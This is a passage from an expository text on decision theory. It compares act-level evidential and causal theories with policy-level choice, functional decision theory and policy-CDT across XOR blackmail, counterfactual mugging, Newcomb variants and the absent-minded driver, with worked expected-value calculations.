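| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Act-EDT does not treat looking as evidence about the contents, so it gives an agent who looks a 50% chance of seeing a million. Future-policy EDT also counts the plan to take one box as evidence, and rates looking and then one-boxing as highly as one-boxing without looking. But that plan is not time-consistent, because the agent would take both boxes once it had seen inside.

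### Plans made before any observation

An agent that could keep to such a plan would be using prior-policy choice. It would choose the best policy before observing anything, then use its observations only to look up which act the policy assigns. A future-policy agent also plans ahead, but it makes a new plan after each observation, using its updated probabilities.

The philosopher Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, proposed a theory of this kind, called cohesive decision theory. It tells agents to do whatever they would have bound themselves to do at the start, if they had been able to. The value of a strategy S is

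Σ P₀(w | S) × u₀(w)

where w ranges over the ways the world might be, and P₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. This is the evidential version. A causal version replaces the conditional probability with a causal one.

Meacham takes an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius that shows how much this can change EDT's advice. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win that bet. Act-EDT recommends the Red Sox either way, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. The agent bets on the weaker team every time and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A policy of always backing the Yankees has an expected gain of $7, so prior-policy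 choice recommends betting on the Yankees, as act-CDT does.

Several people objected to Meacham that agents should do what seems reasonable given their current beliefs, not their initial ones. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means whatever the standard theory recommends. Agents who follow cohesive decision theory don't ignore what they have learned, because a strategy can assign different acts to agents with different evidence.

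It is less clear which beliefs count as initial. The first beliefs an agent ever had seem an arbitrary place to start. Meacham finds it more attractive to use the beliefs the agent ought to have with no evidence, but people may disagree about what those are. Meacham also concedes that the theory has some odd results. Under it, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar should go there even if she expects to drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

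### XOR blackmail

In 2015, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein found a simpler case than the betting example, and it has become a standard objection to EDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's description, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A greedy but scrupulously honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do on receiving a letter that asks for $1,000. The letter explains that the predictor sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or she will pay on receiving the letter. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or", or XOR, so the case is known as XOR blackmail. Yudkowsky, in *termite dilemma*, objects that this isn't what people normally mean by "blackmail", since the predictor didn't put the termites there.

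Suppose that the chance of termites is 1% before any letter arrives, and that the predictor is never wrong. The possible outcomes are:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Homeowner who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Now the letter arrives. If the homeowner learned that she was going to pay, she could be certain that the house was sound, and her loss would be $1,000. If she learned that she was going to refuse, she could be certain that it had termites, and her loss would be $1,000,000. Act-EDT therefore recommends paying. Future-policy EDT does too, because she has already seen the letter and has only one act left to plan.

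Before any letter arrives, the two policies have these expected costs:

- Pay if asked: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990
- Refuse if asked: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Prior-policy choice therefore recommends refusing. The $990 difference is the expected cost of paying $1,000 whenever the house is sound. Nothing offsets this cost, because a policy of paying doesn't prevent termites and isn't evidence of a sound house until a letter arrives. Act-CDT also recommends refusing, because paying won't remove any termites, whatever the homeowner now thinks about them.

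An evidential theorist can point out that everyone who receives the letter and pays has a sound house, and everyone who receives it and refuses has termites. But this comparison leaves out the homeowners who never receive a letter. Suppose 10,000 homeowners would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and 100 in each group have termites. No letter goes to the 100 in the first group who have termites, or to the 9,900 in the second group whose houses are sound. When they are counted too, the first group loses $109.9 million and the second loses $100 million.

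Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a better objection than the smoking lesion, because the tickle defence doesn't help. A homeowner who already knows that she is going to pay will still pay, since refusing would still mean termites. They conclude that anyone good enough at prediction could keep extracting money from evidential agents by sending them good news. The only way they see to stop such an agent from paying is to make the agent certain that it won't pay, and EDT then can't assign a value to paying.

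The tickle defence fails because what the letter says is true of the act itself. Suppose instead that the predictor only reads the homeowner's disposition, with 99% accuracy, and that people sometimes act out of character afterwards for unrelated reasons. Once the letter arrives, the chance of termites is about 0.01% if she knows she is disposed to pay and 50% if she knows she is disposed to refuse, whether or not she actually pays. Act-EDT then recommends keeping the $1,000 in both cases. This is the same screening off that led both theories to two-box when an agent knew its own disposition in Newcomb's problem.

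Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the letter case supports Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news, but they prefer their own example of the prisoner who pays for red flashes. That example needs no exotic predictor, and the prisoner interferes with the signal directly.

XOR blackmail also counts against the claim that EDT in effect judges the policy behind an act. EDT itself ranks paying as the worse policy if one applies it before the letter arrives. It recommends paying only because it judges the single act in light of the letter. In Newcomb's problem, the act EDT favours happens to belong to the best policy, so it is easy to mistake EDT's judgement of the act for a judgement of the policy.

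### Counterfactual mugging

In XOR blackmail, EDT disagrees with CDT when it evaluates acts but agrees when it evaluates policies. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, the two theories agree about the act, but choosing a policy from the prior gives a different answer.

An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have paid after tails. The agent first hears about the game when Omega announces that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. Nesov stipulates that the offer will never come again, so the agent can't gain anything later by paying now.

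Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Prior-policy choice therefore recommends handing over the money.

After the toss, the agent knows that the coin landed tails. For act-CDT, paying only causes a loss of $100. For act-EDT, paying might be evidence that Omega would have paid out after heads, but the coin landed tails, so this evidence doesn't raise the expected payoff. Both theories therefore assign −$100 to paying and $0 to refusing. Future-policy EDT gives the same answer because it also starts from the knowledge that the coin landed tails. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* also describes CDT and EDT as refusing, and contrasts them with updateless decision theory, a form of prior-policy choice, which pays.

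Nesov is drawn to both answers. Paying looks absurd once the coin has landed, but an agent who had known about the game in advance would have wanted to guarantee that it would pay, for example by signing a contract with a penalty for refusing. One reader defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had explained that the agent would not get the $10,000 because it would have refused to pay. The agent would then wish it were the sort of agent that pays. Another reader replied that the coin has already landed, and that the agent does not face an even chance of getting $10,000.

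The complaint that Meacham tried to answer is stronger here than in XOR blackmail. A homeowner who refuses to pay after receiving the letter can justify her refusal by her current interests, since paying won't save her house. Someone who pays Omega can only appeal to a benefit they know they will never receive.

Readers also invented No-mega, a predictor who gives $10,000 to people who would *not* have paid Omega. Suppose an agent expects to meet one of the two and assigns probability p to meeting No-mega. The policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%.

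Strict prior-policy choice evaluates policies with the probabilities from before the meeting, so No-mega still matters after Omega has appeared. The right act for someone standing in front of Omega can therefore depend on how likely they once were to meet No-mega instead. This makes it much more important to say which prior the theory should use. XOR blackmail doesn't have this difficulty, because refusing is the better policy for any prior chance of termites below 100%.

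### A thousand numbered agents

Omega's offer involves one agent and two ways a coin might land. A forum writer known as loops (2026), in *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, describes a case in which the same conflict arises between agents who all exist. (FDT is functional decision theory.)

A thousand identical agents can't communicate and care only about their own money. Each can volunteer, which costs $1, or do nothing. If at least one agent volunteers, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1,000,000. The agents reason deterministically and have no source of randomness, so if they all have the same information, they will all do the same thing. Then either everyone volunteers and loses $1, or nobody volunteers and nobody gains or loses anything, so doing nothing is better.

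Now each agent learns its own serial number, from 1 to 1,000. The payoffs don't change, but the agents can now act differently from one another. One possible policy is "volunteer if your number is 1, and otherwise do nothing". For an agent who doesn't yet know its number, and who expects the other 999 to follow the same policy, this is worth

0.999 × $1,000,000 − 0.001 × $1 ≈ $999,000

This is even better than the agents could do by randomising. If each volunteered with a probability of about 0.7%, which is close to optimal for these payoffs, they would average about $992,000.

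loops says that agents who follow CDT or EDT still won't volunteer. The payoffs show why, without any need to work out how strongly the agents' choices correlate. A volunteer always loses $1, whatever the others do, and an agent who does nothing never loses anything. No probabilities could make volunteering the better act, whether they come from conditioning or from intervention. All 1,000 agents end up with nothing.

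The successful policy has 1,000 equally good versions, one for each possible volunteer, and the agents must all choose the same one. If they broke the tie in different ways, there might be several volunteers or none. loops argues that they will agree, because they use the same deterministic procedure and choose a policy before taking their own numbers into account. A commenter doubted that a good decision theory must be able to break ties in this way.

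The policy also requires agent 1 to lose a dollar for nothing. Once that agent knows its number, it has no selfish reason to adopt the policy, just as someone who knows that Omega's coin landed tails has no selfish reason to become someone who pays. loops draws the same comparison and notes that the policy ignores fairness between the agents. The case may still seem more favourable to prior-policy choice than counterfactual mugging does, because the 999 people who get rich are real.

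### Which disagreements depend on the level

The table compares the act theories with an evidential form of prior-policy choice, which conditions on the whole policy using the agent's initial probabilities. Future-policy EDT agrees with act-EDT in every row because, when the agent chooses, it has no later act whose evidence could change the recommendation.

| Problem | Act-CDT | Act-EDT | Prior-policy choice |
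|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, opaque box | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Newcomb, million in plain view | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Toxoplasmosis | Pet | Don't pet | Don't pet |
| Yankees and Red Sox | Yankees | Red Sox | Yankees |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Numbered volunteers | Nobody volunteers | Nobody volunteers | One agent volunteers |

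Evidential theory comes to agree with act-CDT in two rows, the baseball bets and XOR blackmail. A causal graph of the second shows what they have in common:

termites → letter ← prediction ← disposition → payment

The letter is an effect of both the termites and the prediction. Before it arrives, the chance of termites is 1% whether or not the homeowner is disposed to pay. Her disposition becomes correlated with termites only once she observes the letter. Similarly, the announcement that a bet will win depends on both the bet and the game. Prior-policy choice evaluates policies before any such observation, so these correlations don't affect it. It would also stop Isaacs and Levinstein's prisoner from paying for red flashes, since a policy of paying is no evidence of how the coin landed. And it would stop Muggsy, in Stern's example, from taking up smoking because he is short, since his height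 is likewise an effect of two unrelated genes.

In the toxoplasmosis problem, the correlation arises because the parasite influences how the agent tends to behave before the agent observes anything. A policy of petting kittens is therefore evidence of the parasite, just as a single act of petting is, and EDT still recommends leaving the kitten alone. The same is true of the smoking lesion, so an evidential theorist who wants to smoke gains nothing by switching from acts to policies and needs something like the tickle defence instead.

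Act-CDT and act-EDT agree about what to do in transparent Newcomb, counterfactual mugging and the numbered volunteers. Someone who thinks both are wrong in these cases has an argument for judging policies rather than acts, but not for preferring one theory to the other.

When the box is opaque, the two theories can still disagree even if they judge policies instead of acts. Meacham imagines a predictor who makes the prediction before the agent is born. Even if the agent could bind itself to any policy at the start of its life, it would be too late to influence what is in the box. A causal agent would therefore bind itself to taking both boxes, while an evidential agent would bind itself to taking one.

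The numbered agents face a similar problem. An agent who treats its own policy as evidence of what the other 999 will do has a strong reason to adopt the policy with one volunteer. But if it holds the other agents' policies fixed and considers only what its own would cause, never volunteering is better if its number turns out to be 1 and at least as good otherwise.

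## Whether causal theory has a policy version of its own

EDT's advice about the baseball bets and XOR blackmail changes when it is applied to policies chosen in advance. CDT can also have a policy version, if a policy is a standing disposition that a predictor reads. A version of CDT that intervenes on this disposition takes one box in Newcomb's problem. A formal result seems to rule out a policy version, as we would expect if CDT judges only acts, but the result covers only policies defined as lists of future acts.

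### Intervening on a whole plan

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* extends CDT over time much as it extends EDT. With the same symbols as in the evidential formulas, the causal value of an act is

V_cau(h, a_t) = Σ μ(e_t | h, do(a_t)) × [u(e_t) + V_cau(h, a_t, e_t)]

One could instead intervene on every act that the policy π assigns from now until the last step m, which is written do(π_{t:m}). The corresponding change to EDT produced a second theory. Under CDT, according to Proposition 7 of the paper, it makes no difference to what the agent expects to observe next:

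μ(e_t | h, do(π_{t:m})) = μ(e_t | h, do(a_t))

Here a_t is the act that π assigns to h. The proof also uses s, the hidden state, which covers whatever the agent can't see that may influence its acts and observations. In Newcomb's problem this includes the contents of the opaque box. With two steps left, the proof goes as follows:

1. Without intervention, the probability of a course of events, given s, is the product of four factors. There is one for each act and one for each observation, and each factor depends on s and on what has already happened.
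2. Intervening on both acts removes their two factors. The agent's beliefs about s stay as they were, so what remains is Σ μ(s | h) × μ(e_t | s, h, a_t) × μ(e_{t+1} | s, h, a_t, e_t, a_{t+1}), summed over the hidden states.
3. To find the probability of e_t alone, one adds up the results for every possible e_{t+1}. The last factor then comes to 1, because the agent is certain to observe something.
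4. This leaves Σ μ(s | h) × μ(e_t | s, h, a_t), which is also the result of intervening on the first act alone.

For a longer plan, one repeats the third step, starting from the end. If the agent conditions instead, the factor for the second act stays in the product. That factor can vary with the hidden state s, so the plan can be evidence about s.

In the kitten and doctor example, 400 of 1,000 agents who skip the doctor fall ill before they meet a kitten. Conditioning on the plan to leave kittens alone discards the agents who don't fit it, and 32% of the remaining 620 fell ill early. Intervening makes all 1,000 agents follow the plan, so the rate stays at 40%. It would also be 40% if they all planned to pet any kitten they met. A causal agent therefore values skipping the doctor and petting any kitten at 0.5 × (−10) + 0.6 × 1 = −4.4, and pays the doctor's fee of 4 instead.

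This is the best formal support for calling CDT a theory of acts. A causal agent can plan any distance ahead, but it learns nothing about the hidden state from its plan.

### Limits of the proof

Proposition 7 covers only the next observation. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses at the first step but gets the money at the second, after an irrelevant second act. Once the choice is in the past, the formula for V_cau treats it as evidence about the hidden state, like the rest of the history. At the first step, the formula therefore assigns $990,000 to one-boxing and $11,000 to two-boxing, so the agent takes one box just because the payment is delayed.

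A causal agent can reasonably learn from what it has done, but it shouldn't count what it would learn from an act as a reason to do it. Intervening on both acts together, as a single plan, fixes this problem. If the agent starts out 50% confident that the box is full, the expected payoff is then $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both, so an agent following the corrected theory still takes both. The problem doesn't affect the paper's own examples, because in each two-step example the first act is independent of the hidden state.

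CDT's advice also depends on what the modeller puts in the hidden state. One could model Newcomb's problem with no hidden contents, so that chance fills the box after the act, 99% of the time for one-boxers and 1% of the time for two-boxers. The probabilities of acts and observations would stay the same, so EDT's advice wouldn't change. But CDT would recommend one box, because in this model the act influences the contents. The story of Newcomb's problem rules this model out. For cases where the story is less clear, Everitt and colleagues say that finding a general principle is still an open question.

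The proof also assumes that every later act is an intervention, but Stern's *Decision and Intervention* rejects this assumption for some decisions. The assumption seems harder to defend for future acts than for present ones, because someone planning tomorrow's choice knows that tomorrow's moods and habits will help to produce it.

For Newcomb's problem, the model's most important limit is that it has no variable for the policy. The graph has arrows from the hidden state to each act, and "following a policy" means setting those acts one by one. It doesn't represent a policy that existed before the prediction and helped to cause it.

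### Paying to influence the prediction

A causal agent can still influence the prediction if it acts early enough. In Everitt and colleagues' contract case, with its $300,000 fee and $2,000 penalty for two-boxing, an agent who signs before the prediction leads the predictor to expect one-boxing. The causal values are:

| Policy | Value under CDT |
|---|---|
| Sign, then take one box | $700,000 |
| Sign, then take both boxes | $699,000 |
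| Refuse, then take one box | $500,000 |
| Refuse, then take both boxes | $501,000 |

Taking both boxes gains $1,000 but now triggers a $2,000 penalty, so a causal agent who has signed will take one box. The third row illustrates Proposition 7. An agent who merely plans to take one box remains 50% confident that the box is full, because the plan does not influence the prediction.

That 50% overstates the value of refusing. A causal agent who knows it will take both boxes should expect a reliable predictor to predict this, so refusing is worth only $11,000. Signing would then be worthwhile at any price below $989,000, compared with $499,000 on the paper's figures.

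If the contract arrives after the prediction, the causal agent refuses to sign it, because signing costs $300,000 and leads the agent to give up another $1,000, whatever is in the box.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar test with two offers. The first binds a causal agent to take one box and takes effect before the prediction. The second binds it not to smoke in the smoking lesion case and takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent would readily accept the first offer but reject the second, since giving up smoking has no effect on the lesion. So CDT distinguishes the two cases if the agent can act early enough, even though act-CDT treats them alike at the moment of choice.

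### Moving the intervention to the policy

Policy-CDT builds this distinction into the choice itself. It adds the disposition to the graph, as a cause of both the prediction and the act, and intervenes there:

U(π) = Σ P(o | do(π)) × u(o)

Here do(π) sets the disposition, and the prediction and the act both follow from it. With a 99% accurate predictor and an agent who always acts in character, a one-boxing disposition is worth $990,000 and a two-boxing disposition $11,000. Policy-CDT therefore takes one box. In the smoking lesion case the graph is

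cancer ← lesion → disposition → smoking

and changing the disposition leaves the lesion alone, so policy-CDT smokes. Neither act-CDT nor act-EDT gives this pair of answers, unless EDT's defenders appeal to something like the tickle defence in one case and not the other.

In the thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a theory of this kind and answers three objections. For Barnett, a policy maps every decision problem to an act, and anyone who chooses to one-box is also "choosing to have been" the kind of agent who one-boxes.

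One objection is that agents can't choose their policies. Barnett replies that a policy is just a collection of problems paired with acts, so an agent who is free to choose an act is also free to choose among the policies that contain it. This is convincing if a policy is a list. But the predictor scanned the agent's brain yesterday, and choosing an act today doesn't determine what state the brain was in then, so the reply doesn't show that the agent has any control over the state that caused the prediction.

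Barnett also argues that policy-CDT does not change the problem by asking which policy would be best, since the theory still recommends an act and differs only in how it evaluates that act. Policy-CDT does recommend acts, but act-causalists object to how it evaluates them.

The third objection is that policy-CDT may forget that people make mistakes. Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, and that anyone who registered last year gets $100 off. The best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. But the agent can't remember registering, and thinks the chance that it did is p. Under CDT, joining is worth

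p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100 × p − $50

so the agent should join only if p is at least 50%. A theory that simply followed the best policy would tell it to join regardless. Barnett argues that a careful formalisation avoids this and agrees with CDT.

Policy-CDT's recommendation depends on where the policy sits in the causal graph. If last year's registration is an effect of the policy, intervening on the policy makes registration certain, and the agent joins. To get the right answer, the graph has to include the possibility that the agent didn't follow its policy last year. An agent using policy-CDT therefore needs a reason to treat yesterday's brain scan, but not last year's registration, as a reliable effect of its policy. In many cases it will have one, since it may have a record of the predictor's accuracy but no record of how reliably it follows its own policy.

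### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give policies a place in the formalism. In their graphs, each ordinary variable has a "mechanism" that determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. The relevant part of Newcomb's problem looks like this:

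prediction ← prediction mechanism ← decision rule → decision

The prediction and the decision determine the payoff. Act-CDT intervenes on the decision, which removes the causal arrow into it and leaves the prediction unchanged, while Policy-CDT intervenes on the rule, which changes both the prediction and the decision.

The two interventions correspond to different experiments. To measure the effects that matter to act-CDT, a researcher would assign acts to players at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. One-boxers and two-boxers would then find the million equally often. For policy-CDT, the researcher would assign decision rules at random and let the predictor examine the players afterwards. Players with the one-boxing rule would then find the million 99% of the time, and the others 1%. Both experiments measure causal effects, so the idea of causation doesn't by itself require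 CDT to evaluate acts rather than rules.

MacDermott and colleagues call policy-CDT "updateless CDT", because it also ignores what the agent has observed. This matters when the agent can see the million. If a theory intervenes on the rule but takes into account that the box is full, two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more. To recommend one box, a theory must intervene on the rule and evaluate it as if the agent had seen nothing.

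They suggest that intervening on the rule while still using one's observations will rarely give different advice from intervening on the act. But the advice does differ in the opaque version of Newcomb's problem. The agent there has no relevant observation to ignore, so the advice changes from taking two boxes to taking one entirely because the intervention is on the rule instead of the act.

They compare the theories on three problems:

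| Theory | Newcomb, opaque box | Newcomb, million in plain view | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Policy-CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Evidential prior-policy choice | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Functional decision theory | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Policy-CDT defects against the copy because, in the causal graph, the shared source code produces each program's decision rule separately. Intervening on one program's rule therefore doesn't change the other's, just as intervening on one program's act doesn't change the other's.

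The answer would change if the intervention came one step earlier, on the source code. Both programs would then cooperate, and the effect would still be physical. Similarly, when one program is copied from another, an intervention on the original changes both only if it happens before the copying.

One can classify decision theories by where they place the intervention, and this example shows how much depends on that point. But one can't keep moving the point earlier whenever that gives a better result. In the smoking lesion case, moving it one step before the disposition would mean choosing whether to have the lesion, which nobody can choose. A pluralist might say that several points matter, each for a different notion of rationality, and that these notions can conflict. This would explain why people feel drawn to both choices in Newcomb's problem, but an agent facing the boxes would still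 need a way to decide which notion to act on.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on something more abstract than a disposition. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and ask which output would have the best results. With F for that output, the formula is

U(a) = Σ P(o | do(F = a)) × u(o)

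Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world add 6,288 and 1,048. If both work properly, they display 7,336, although neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. Similarly, an accurate predictor's model of an agent computes roughly what the agent will compute. When an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines that the predictor expected this, so it takes only one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent smokes because the lesion does not compute the agent's decision.

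When the agent faces an exact copy of itself, it imagines both programs producing the same output, and cooperates. The programs don't need a shared physical cause. Two species that had never met could build calculators that agreed, and two decision-makers who had independently arrived at the same function would agree too. Policy-CDT can't reproduce this reasoning, because setting one decision-maker's physical disposition would leave the other's unchanged.

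FDT also has an act version and a policy version. The formula above is the act version, which chooses one output for the situation the agent is in. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the policy version, which chooses a mapping from observations to acts. According to loops, the difference matters for the thousand numbered volunteers. Each agent has seen a different number, so the act version might treat their decisions as independent, in which case nobody would volunteer. The policy version chooses one rule for all of them, under which exactly one agent volunteers.

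### Whether functional decision theory is well defined

A function has only one output for a given input. If F is "one box", then F being "two boxes" is as impossible as 6,288 and 1,048 adding up to something other than 7,336. Yet to compare the options, an agent using FDT has to work out what would follow if F were "two boxes".

Barnett argues that this makes the theory unusable if "what would follow" means what classical logic can prove. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one could prove that the rejected option would bring any amount of money. Barnett instead proposes imagining that the agent had a different decision procedure, which may be false but isn't contradictory.

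Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar alternative and reject it. The predictor modelled the agent's actual procedure, so imagining a different procedure helps only if one also imagines that the predictor modelled that one instead. In their view, this brings back the original difficulty. But the difficulty need not return if the procedure is a physical state that existed before the scan. If the brain had been different on the night of the scan, the scanner would have detected something different, and ordinary causal reasoning is enough to show this. Their objection is stronger when the predictor reasons about the function without examining the agent.

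They call the remaining difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. *Cheating Death in Damascus* likewise accepts that a full statement of FDT will need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar enough to count. MacDermott and colleagues add that a researcher can randomise acts or physical decision rules, but nobody has explained how to discover, even in principle, what would happen if a function had a different output.

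*A cat-belling problem for FDT*, a forum post by jessicata (2026), goes further and argues that FDT is ill-defined. The post expresses the required counterfactuals as statements about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of computer programs. A typical one describes what would be true if a certain machine halted with output "two boxes", when in fact it halts with "one box". Standard theories of arithmetic can prove what any halting machine outputs, so they contradict the supposition. The post holds that there are no such counterfactuals for a better theory to discover. It applies this argument only to FDT as published in 2017, not to related proposals such as a logical version of EDT.

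The comparison with mathematicians supports FDT less than its defenders need. Someone who asks what would follow if a famous conjecture were false usually doesn't know whether it is false, and is treating its falsehood as something they might discover. An agent could treat its own output the same way before it has finished calculating. But it would then be conditioning on its output, which leads to a form of EDT, and FDT is supposed to do something other than conditioning.

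MacDermott and colleagues similarly recommend falling back on an evidential theory that chooses policies without using observations. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. They say the two theories seem to disagree only about problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined. But Yudkowsky and Soares introduced FDT partly as a theory that would recommend both one-boxing and smoking, so the substitute gives up one of FDT's main attractions.

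None of this counts against policy-CDT, as long as the policy is a physical disposition. The theory's counterfactuals then describe how a brain or a program might have been, and they involve no contradiction.

### Once the prediction is in the past

Act-causalists have a simpler objection, which applies to both policy-CDT and FDT. Suppose the predictor scans the agent on Sunday and the agent chooses on Monday. Policy-CDT's $990,000 is the value of having a one-boxing disposition on Sunday. The agent might still change its disposition on Monday, but this would not change the prediction, so two-boxing is again worth $1,000 more.

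According to Barnett, the philosopher James Joyce holds that a causal agent may wish it had a one-boxer's options but can't treat them as its own. *On Functional Decision Theory* also accepts that one-boxers do better when both boxes are transparent, but still calls two-boxing the rational choice. On this view, policy-CDT correctly answers a question that arose on Sunday.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a correct theory should endorse its own use. CDT advises agents to stop following it in future Newcomb problems, but to keep following it in those where the prediction has already been made. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce and Burgess accept this inconsistency over time as rational. Act-causalists can explain the difference in advice by pointing out that changing one's disposition would influence a future prediction but not a past one.

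The act-causalists' reply is harder to accept in Parfit's hitchhiker, a case that Yudkowsky and Soares consider equivalent to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. A driver finds someone dying in a desert and offers a lift to town in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the expected cost is $10,990 for a hitchhiker disposed to pay and $990,000 for one disposed to refuse. A hitchhiker who follows act-CDT would keep the money once in town, so the driver will usually leave them behind. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, though Yudkowsky and Soares allow that gratitude may be influencing this judgment.

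Policy choice looks much worse in an example from *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes, and sees a live bomb in the left-hand one. The right-hand box is safe but costs a small fee. A predictor puts a bomb in the left-hand box if it expects the person to choose the right-hand box on seeing a bomb there, and it errs only once in a trillion trillion cases.

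FDT and policy-CDT both recommend taking Left. Before the prediction, a rule of taking Left saves the fee and carries only a negligible risk of death. But someone already looking at the bomb will die if they take Left, while taking Right costs only the small fee, and they have no future predictions to influence. A defender can correctly say that people who follow the rule will almost never be in this position, but that gives the person in front of the bomb no reason to take Left.

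## Whether choosing act by act can reproduce the best policy

For the person facing the bomb, the best policy recommends an act that looks absurd at the moment of choice. In other problems, judging acts and judging policies need not conflict, because an agent that judges one act at a time can follow the best policy without going against its own standards. Whether it can do so depends on what it believes about where it is in the problem and what it assumes about its choices elsewhere.

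### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) describes a driver in a bar who is planning the trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and a driver who passes both can only stop at a motel (worth 1). The two exits look the same, and at either one the driver won't remember whether they have already passed the other. Any plan must therefore treat both exits alike.

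Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The driver can do better by randomising. If they continue with probability c at each junction, the plan is worth

4 × c(1 − c) + 1 × c² = 4c − 3c²

This is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Out of 900 trips on this plan, 300 end at the first exit, 200 at home and 400 at the motel.

All 900 trips reach the first junction and 600 reach the second, so 900 of the 1,500 arrivals are at the first. On this way of counting, a driver who reaches a junction should have a credence of 3/5 that it is the first.

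A causal driver assumes that the choice at the other junction will follow the plan, whatever they do at this one. Continuing from the first junction is then worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and the two acts compare as follows:

- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Exiting and continuing are equally good, so the driver can randomise as planned. The plan has more support than indifference alone, because a driver who expected to continue more than 2/3 of the time would prefer to exit, and one who expected to continue less often would prefer to continue.

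An evidential driver expects to choose the same way at both junctions. With the credence still at 3/5, continuing with probability c is worth

3/5 × (4c − 3c²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3c)

where 4 − 3c is the value of being at the second junction. This is highest at c = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. The driver therefore abandons the plan, even though continuing with probability 1/3 was worth only 1 when viewed from the bar.

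The credence was based on the old plan, so changing the plan changes the credence too. Piccione and Rubinstein show that only c = 4/9 stays the same under repeated revision, and that plan is worth about 1.19 when judged from the bar. An evidential driver who worked out a separate credence for each value of c before comparing the values would choose about 0.53, which is worth 1.28 from the bar. In both cases, the driver gives up the best plan after learning only that they have reached a junction, which they always knew would happen.

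Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), deny that there is any paradox. They evaluate the choice at one junction while holding the choice at the other fixed, and they argue, there and again in *The Forgetful Passenger*, that the best decision when planning is also the best when acting. Itzhak Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* attributes the paradox to the model, arguing that a well-formulated problem never puts two indistinguishable choices on the same path. Piccione and Rubinstein think it is natural to assume that the other choice is fixed, and also natural to assume that it will match the present one, but that neither assumption is always right.

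### Two rules for self-locating belief

The driver's credence is a *self-locating belief*, a belief about where or when one is rather than about what the world is like. The best-known example is Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads.

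Elga's answer was 1/3, because she can't tell the three possible wakings apart and has no reason to favour any of them. David Lewis's answer was 1/2, because she has learned nothing new about the coin. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, turns these answers into general rules, in a chapter that became the 2010 paper "Putting a Value on Beauty". Under the Halfer Rule, the probability of a possible history does not depend on how many indistinguishable moments it contains. Under the Thirder Rule, one multiplies the probability of each history by the number of such moments and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

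credence in W = P(W) × N(W) / Σ P(W*) × N(W*)

Here W is a history, N(W) is the number of moments in W that the agent might now be at, and the sum is over all possible histories.

Of the driver's 900 trips, 300 contain one junction and 600 contain two. Thirding gives the two-junction trips double weight, so the credence in being at the first junction is 900/1,500, or 3/5. Halfing gives every trip the same weight and splits it evenly between that trip's junctions, so the credence is (300 + 600/2)/900, or 2/3.

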